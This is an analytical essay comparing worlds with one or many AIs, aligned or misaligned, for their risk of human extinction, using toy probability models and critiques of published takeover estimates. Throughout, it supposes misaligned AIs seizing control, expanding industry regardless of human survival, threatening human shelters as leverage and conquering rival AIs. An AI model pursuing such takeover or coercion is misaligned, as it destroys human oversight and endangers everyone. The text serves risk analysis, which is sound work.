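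*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* is less optimistic, because a misaligned AI needs to win in only one field that is sufficient for a takeover, however strong the defences are in the others. Suppose there are five such fields and defenders have an independent 95 percent chance of holding each. They would hold all five only 77 percent of the time. Layered defences would improve those odds. If each field had three independent layers that each stopped 80 percent of attacks, defenders would hold a given field 99.2 percent of the time and all five 96 percent of the time. But if the AIs running the layers had the same blind spots, the same attack might get through all three.

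Protectors also have to obey the law. A security company's AI may have few legal options outside its clients' own systems, and an AI working for the police can act only after somebody has broken the law within its territory. If a military AI acts abroad, the other country may treat it as an act of war. A misaligned AI can ignore these limits. Its legal owner may also refuse to let anyone stop it, either because they don't believe it is dangerous or because they want it to take over. Protectors have some advantages too, including public trust, legal access to money and the cooperation of the authorities.

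The imbalance is worse when extinction is a side effect of what an AI does. Barak's points concern agents that set out to do harm, which takes planning and can fail, but pollution and waste heat can do harm without anyone planning it. Protectors have to preserve every condition that human life depends on, while a misaligned AI could kill everyone by spoiling just one. It might not break any law if it builds its factories in a country with weak rules.

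Protectors can't prevent this just by restraining themselves. Suppose the Earth can absorb the heat and waste of an industry 100 times as large as the present one, and misaligned AIs own 1 percent of industry while aligned AIs own the rest. If all industry doubles every two months, it reaches the limit in about 13 months. If every aligned AI stops growing immediately, the misaligned AIs still reach the limit in a little over 26 months, so stopping gains people only about 13 months. After the first 13 months, the misaligned AIs would already own half of all industry, and the protectors would have lost the majority they needed to stop them.

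Here the strategy-stealing assumption is much less reassuring. Aligned AIs could copy the misaligned ones, grow just as fast and keep their 99 percent, but this growth would destroy the surface of the Earth twice as soon. The aligned AIs might control nearly the whole future on behalf of people who could no longer live outdoors. People could survive in shelters, but a misaligned AI could threaten to destroy these unless the aligned AIs gave up some of their resources. The aligned AIs would have no human hostages to threaten in return.

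Protectors therefore need to stop misaligned industry while the protectors are still much stronger. They might attack, and the result would depend partly on the size of their lead and on how long attack and defence take to prepare. Or they could offer a bargain in which everyone pauses together. Nobody would lose any share, so a misaligned AI with 1 percent of industry would do better to accept and keep its share than to fight the owners of the other 99 percent. The offer would be much less persuasive if the two sides were evenly matched or if misaligned AIs could hide their factories.

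The protectors would also have to act together, even though their owners may be rivals. An American AI and a Chinese AI could both want to shut down a rogue industry but disagree about who should send forces into whose territory. Either government might tolerate a misaligned AI that was doing more damage to the other side. A coalition strong enough to overrule every remaining AI, if one formed, could also limit its own members' factories.

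## Which world is more dangerous, and what reverses the answer

Of the five worlds, the one with a single AI that obeys a sane owner is probably the least likely to end in human extinction, and the one with many AIs that serve no human is probably the most likely. The other three are much harder to rank.

| World | Main route to extinction | What protects people | What would change its place in the ranking |
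|---|---|---|---|
| One AI serving no human | Industry that the AI has no wish to restrain | A faint preference for keeping people alive, which is enough because waiting is so cheap | Strong evidence that misaligned AIs do, or don't, care slightly about people |
| Many AIs serving no human | A race or war in which no AI can afford to wait | A bargain that covers every AI with heavy industry | AIs that keep bargains well and differ in how much they care |
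| One AI serving its owners | An owner who doesn't mind if people die, or a mistake that nobody corrects | The owner's own need for air, and the power to halt all industry with one order | A ruthless owner, or a war to prevent the monopoly |
| Many AIs serving rival owners | An industrial race or a war that no owner can stop alone | Owners who want to live and can make treaties | A treaty that the owners can check and enforce |
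| A mixture | Misaligned industry that the aligned AIs fail to stop in time | Aligned AIs with enough power to stop it | The number of aligned AIs that people need, and whether those AIs keep their share of power |

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose no AI serves a human. A lone AI can spare people at almost no loss, while an AI with rivals may lose a large share of the future by waiting. If every AI is equally likely to care about people, this is a reason to expect one AI to be safer than many. Many AIs can still be safer if their attitudes differ, because an AI that cares about people can offer the others something in return for holding back.

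Let *c* be the chance that any given AI cares enough to spare people when doing so is cheap, and *b* the chance that rival AIs can strike a bargain and keep it. One AI spares people with probability *c*. If *n* AIs have independent attitudes, and people survive only through a bargain, the chance of survival is

*b* × (1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*).

If *c* is 15 percent, ten misaligned AIs are safer than one only if *b* exceeds 19 percent. The threshold is 50 percent if *c* is 50 percent, and 85 percent if *c* is 85 percent. Roughly, then, many misaligned AIs are safer than one if rivals are more likely to keep a bargain than a lone AI is to care.

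This explains how two people can agree about bargaining and still rank the worlds differently. Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, puts the chance of at least a slight motive to spare people at 85 percent, and a sceptical reader put it at 15 percent at most. If both gave AIs an even chance of keeping a bargain, Greenblatt should prefer one misaligned AI and the reader should prefer ten. But if all ten AIs share the same attitude, the chance of survival is *b* × *c*, which cannot exceed *c*. The formula also slightly underestimates the chance of survival with many AIs, since some people might survive a race in shelters.

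If every AI obeys a human owner, one AI again looks safer, because a sole owner can stop all industry, while rivals have to agree to stop. The exception is a sole owner who doesn't care whether people live. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 20 percent with rival owners (mostly from races and wars), 2 percent with a sole owner who wants people to live, and 100 percent with a sole owner who is indifferent. One owner is then safer unless the chance of getting an indifferent one is above about 18 percent.

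Critch guesses that as many as 10 percent of AI developers are comfortable with human extinction, which is below the 18 percent threshold. But whoever wins a struggle for total power may be worse than the average developer, so the chance that the winner is comfortable with extinction could plausibly reach 18 percent. Indifferent people among ten rival owners would also raise the 20 percent, so the real threshold is probably somewhat higher.

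### One AI drawn at random against a mixture

People who have to choose before anyone knows whether alignment will work face a gamble on a single AI. Its risk is an average over the two ways the gamble can turn out:

**unipolar risk = *p* × (risk if aligned) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if misaligned)**

In this example, *p* is the chance that the AI is aligned. The risk is 2 percent if it is aligned, an invented figure, and 25 percent if it is misaligned, Greenblatt's estimate for takeovers in general. The risk in a mixed world is 10 percent whatever *p* is.

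If *p* is 0.1, the single AI's risk is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 25, or 22.7 percent, and the mixture is much safer. If *p* is 0.9, the risk is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 25, or 4.3 percent, and the single AI is safer. The answer reverses where the two risks are equal, at *p* = (25 − 10) / (25 − 2), or about 0.65.

That reversal point moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Assumption changed | The single AI becomes safer when *p* is above |
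|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Mixed world carries 5% instead of 10% | 0.87 |
| Mixed world carries 20% | 0.22 |
| Mixed world carries 25% or more | 0 (it is safer at any chance of alignment) |
| Misaligned AI carries 15% instead of 25% | 0.38 |
| Misaligned AI carries 78% | 0.89 |
| Aligned AI carries 0% instead of 2% | 0.60 |
| Aligned AI carries 5% | 0.75 |

The 78 percent is the chance of extinction or near-extinction after a takeover, calculated from Levin's figures on the assumption that all of his bad outcomes involve takeovers. The 15 percent takes into account that a lone AI may be safer than the groups of AIs that Greenblatt's estimate also covers.

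The weakest part of the illustration is that it fixes the mixture's risk at 10 percent, because a world with hardly any aligned AIs should be more dangerous than one with hardly any misaligned ones. Suppose there are 20 AIs, each with a 10 percent chance of being aligned, and the risk is 5 percent if enough of them are aligned to protect people and 50 percent if not. If one protector is enough, the overall risk is between 10 and 11 percent, close to the assumed figure. If people need three, it is about 35 percent, and the single AI is safer even though it is probably misaligned. The case for a mixture at low *p* therefore depends on a very small minority of aligned AIs being able to protect people.

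### If the AIs all succeed or all fail

A mixture can exist only if some AIs turn out aligned and others don't. The 2025 paper *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines whether different alignment techniques share failure modes.

 

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) includes reinforcement learning from human feedback among those techniques. Developers fit one model to human judgements, then train another to give answers that the first scores highly. If every developer relies on this method and it has a flaw that appears only in very capable systems, all their AIs could fail together.

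Suppose the many AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned. If they are aligned but have rival owners, the risk of extinction is 20 percent, and if they are misaligned, it is 50 percent. For a single AI, the risks are still 2 percent if it is aligned and 25 percent if it is misaligned.

| Chance of alignment (*p*) | One AI | Mixture held at 10% | Many AIs, all alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.7% | 10% | 47% |
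| 0.5 | 13.5% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 4.3% | 10% | 23% |

One AI is now 18 to 25 percentage points safer at every value of *p*. Making alignment more or less likely can't reverse this, because one AI is safer than many whether alignment works or fails.

When the AIs are all alike, many are more dangerous than one because their likeness removes the benefit of variety while competition still adds danger. If competition added none, they would carry the same 2 and 25 percent risks as one AI, and their number wouldn't matter. The two illustrations are also hard to reconcile, since a mixture at 10 percent would be safer than a world of fully aligned rivals at 20, and adding misaligned AIs should not normally make people safer. Anyone who accepts the 20 percent for aligned rivals should probably expect at least as much risk from a mixture, and would then prefer one AI whenever *p* is above about 0.22.

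The AIs may fall somewhere between completely alike and completely independent. If *p* is 0.1 and the mixture carries a 10 percent risk, many AIs remain safer than one as long as the chance that they all turn out alike is below about 34 percent. If *p* is 0.5, that chance must be below 14 percent.

The answer depends mostly on how dangerous competition is, how likely alignment is to succeed, and how similar the AIs are to one another. The risk from a single aligned AI matters less within the range tried here, although a ruthless owner could push it far outside that range. Nobody has measured any of these four inputs. The 25 percent is Greenblatt's rough guess, and the 2, 10, 20 and 50 percent only illustrate the arithmetic. Experiments on current models give some evidence about shared errors and about behaviour in simulated crises, but estimating a probability of extinction from either would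 require a lot of speculation.

### Which worlds the published verdicts compare

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare one AI drawn at random with a mixture, and they hold the rate of alignment at 10 percent on both sides, so their comparison is fair. They then generalise that a single AI is safe with roughly the probability that it is aligned. In the formula, this means the risk is zero if the AI is aligned and 100 percent if it is misaligned. If the mixture carries a 10 percent risk, the answer then reverses at *p* = 0.9 instead of 0.65. The more a reader expects alignment to succeed, or misaligned rulers to leave survivors, the less reason that reader has to share their preference for many AIs.

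Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, also compares a gamble on one AI with a population that may include both aligned and misaligned AIs, but doesn't hold the chance of alignment, *p*, fixed. With many AIs, *p* may rise as developers learn from the early ones, or fall as competition eliminates the aligned ones. Millidge points out that most safety research from before today's language models doesn't obviously apply to them, and that developers found workable methods only after years of trial and error. Millidge doesn't settle which world is safer. The essay's main conclusion is that a world of many AIs is more *likely*, because returns to greater intelligence may diminish, hardware takes time to build, and the leading developers are close together in capability.

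Christiano says conflict among powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, but in that scenario every AI is misaligned. His argument supports one misaligned AI over many, and has little bearing on AIs that serve people. In his dispute with Critch over the production web, he kept the number of AIs fixed and varied their loyalty, arguing that firms whose AIs really served them would not let the oxygen run out. Both comparisons are sound, but neither shows whether one obedient AI is safer than many.

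Critch's stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* have no unipolar counterpart. The essay opens with a grid of fast or slow AI development against one superpower or several, and Critch marks both single-superpower boxes "not this post". His suggestion that competition makes runaway factories more likely is a reason to worry about races, but he doesn't compare how dangerous the two worlds would be once they existed.

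The probabilities Critch gave in the discussion have the same limitation. He put at least 10 percent on a race between cultures that ends in extinction, and at most about 3 percent on a single power taking over the world, whether or not that led to extinction. Suppose worlds with many AIs have a 90 percent chance of arising. Critch's 10 percent would then mean that about one in nine of them ends in extinction through a race. Even if a takeover by one power were certain to kill everyone, the 3 percent figure could still hold. Someone could therefore accept both numbers, spend a career on the dangers of many AIs, and still think that living under one would be far more dangerous.

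Even the line between the two categories was unclear in that exchange. Shulman replied that a robot rebellion might well include software from more than one company or country, and it isn't obvious whether Critch's 3 percent would cover such a rebellion.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* mostly compares human institutions. The risks it lists for a world with many AIs are that dangerous technology spreads widely, that someone is always tempted to attempt a takeover, that people get stuck in arrangements nobody likes, and that the United States loses a chance to spread its values. For a world with one AI, the risks are mostly that an organisation becomes corrupt or stagnant. This is closest to the comparison between one owner and rival owners. But the essay also classes both a government takeover of the leading laboratories and an AI that escapes all human control as unipolar scenarios, and these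 carry very different risks of extinction.

The essay also treats many AIs more favourably than one. It proposes a range of remedies for a world of many AIs, including specialised scientific tools in place of general agents, personal AIs that negotiate agreements for their users, and programs that can read one another's code before cooperating. It describes no similar effort to make a single authority accountable. Its conclusion that many AIs may be "the lesser evil" could be right, but part of the advantage comes from comparing a carefully designed world of many AIs with a carelessly designed world of one.

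### How the comparison goes wrong

When people compare one AI with many, they often change the AIs' loyalty as well as their number. In a 2024 forecast, Critch assigned 35 percent to extinction through an early loss of control and 50 percent to extinction through a gradual process involving many AIs, some of which may obey their users perfectly. These routes also differ in whom the AIs serve, speed, and timing, and people reach the gradual process only if they survive the early danger. The higher probability therefore doesn't show that many AIs are more dangerous than one.

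A comparison between one AI and many can also change how capable the AIs are. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of the arguments about AI risk, records one speaker's case that many narrow systems are safer than one concentrated superintelligence. That may be true, but they could be safer only because they are narrow, since a single narrow system would also be fairly harmless. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids this problem by classifying a risk separately by who causes it and by whether one agent or several are involved.

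Another common mistake is to call an AI "aligned" without saying with whom. A commenter on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argued that having several leading AIs raises the chance that at least one is well aligned, but equally the chance that one is badly aligned. The commenter added that people might not be able to defeat a superintelligence but could still tip the balance between two that were fighting. This argument supports having many AIs if "well aligned" means that an AI wants humanity to live, since having even one such AI would be very good news. It gives almost no support if "well aligned" means that an AI obeys its owner, because ten well-aligned AIs could then belong to ten hostile armies, and the AI that people helped to win might turn its owner's weapons on them.

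The third mistake is to treat disempowerment as extinction. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* introduces a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by saying that superhuman AI "could literally wipe out humanity". Nearly half of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to the outcome they were asked about, but that outcome was either extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A researcher who expected everyone to live comfortably under machine rule could have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

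Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also switch between disempowerment and extinction. In their summary, they prefer many AIs because people are less likely to be disempowered, but their thought experiment is about whether humanity survives. Greenblatt distinguishes the two. He says people would lose power in any misaligned takeover, but he expects total extinction in only a quarter of them.

Counting every misaligned takeover as extinction can reverse the answer. If *p* is 0.8, a single AI has a 6.6 percent risk of causing extinction on the inputs used above, compared with 10 percent for a mixture. Counting takeovers that way would raise the single AI's figure to 21.6 percent and make the mixture look safer. But a proper comparison of disempowerment risks would also have to include cases where people lose power in the mixture without dying.

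### When one world turns into another

All of these comparisons assume that a world stays the same, but conquest can turn many AIs into one. With one set of assumed probabilities, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find at least a 92 percent chance that the first powerful AI can eliminate the second. Their figure concerns an early contest between a leader and a latecomer, so it may not apply to an established population. But if a mixed world had the same 92 percent chance of ending under one ruler, and the winner had the usual 10 percent chance of being aligned, the risk of extinction would be 21.7 percent (0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × 22.7). The risk with a single AI from the start is 22.7 percent, so the mixture's advantage would shrink from about 13 points to one. Even a 1.5 percent chance that the war of conquest killed everyone would remove that advantage.

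The weaker AIs could prevent this by combining against the leader. Millidge compares the situation to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a large empire grows faster than its neighbours and eventually swallows them. This often fails against human opponents, who see it coming and form an alliance. AIs could hold one another in check for a long time in the same way. That would preserve the mixture, but players in these games tend to end up in two evenly matched alliances permanently at war, and a war like that between AIs could endanger the people living between them.

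Millidge sees a second opportunity for one AI to pull ahead, when AIs begin sending probes to other stars. An AI that controlled most of the Sun's energy might be able to stop its rivals from launching any. It would have to keep blocking them for thousands or even millions of years, until its own probes were too well established to dislodge. A balance of power that looked permanent on Earth could therefore still end with one AI controlling nearly everything.

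Selection changes whom a population of AIs serves without changing how many there are. Suppose aligned and misaligned AIs start with equal amounts of industry, and the misaligned AIs double theirs every two months. If the aligned AIs grow 10 percent more slowly, they will have only about 4.5 percent of all industry after 44 of those doublings, or a little over seven years. People who chose a mixture of AIs because it carried a 10 percent risk would by then face a 50 percent risk, the illustration's figure for a world where nearly all AIs are misaligned. Better alignment methods or strict policing could increase the aligned share instead. A single AI's loyalty can also change, if its owner dies and it keeps carrying out old orders, or if it designs a successor that serves nobody.

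Treaties can also reduce many powers to one, and this may be the most hopeful kind of change. If rival owners hand control to a shared enforcer, they might cut the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 2 percent. With those numbers, the handover would be worthwhile as long as it had less than about an 18 percent chance of killing everyone. The same threshold applies to an attempt at monopoly by force, but the risk from a war is much more likely to exceed it.

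The moratorium plan in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* passes through several of these worlds. Rival governments first form a coalition to enforce the moratorium. The coalition then has its obedient AI work out how to build a superintelligence that shares human values, and launches that superintelligence as a "sovereign" that no longer takes orders, before a sociopath can seize control. People would then have given up the power to correct the AI, and their survival would depend on whether its values were right. The plan's risk combines the risks of every stage, including the wars it might provoke, so a low risk in the final world would not be enough to recommend it.
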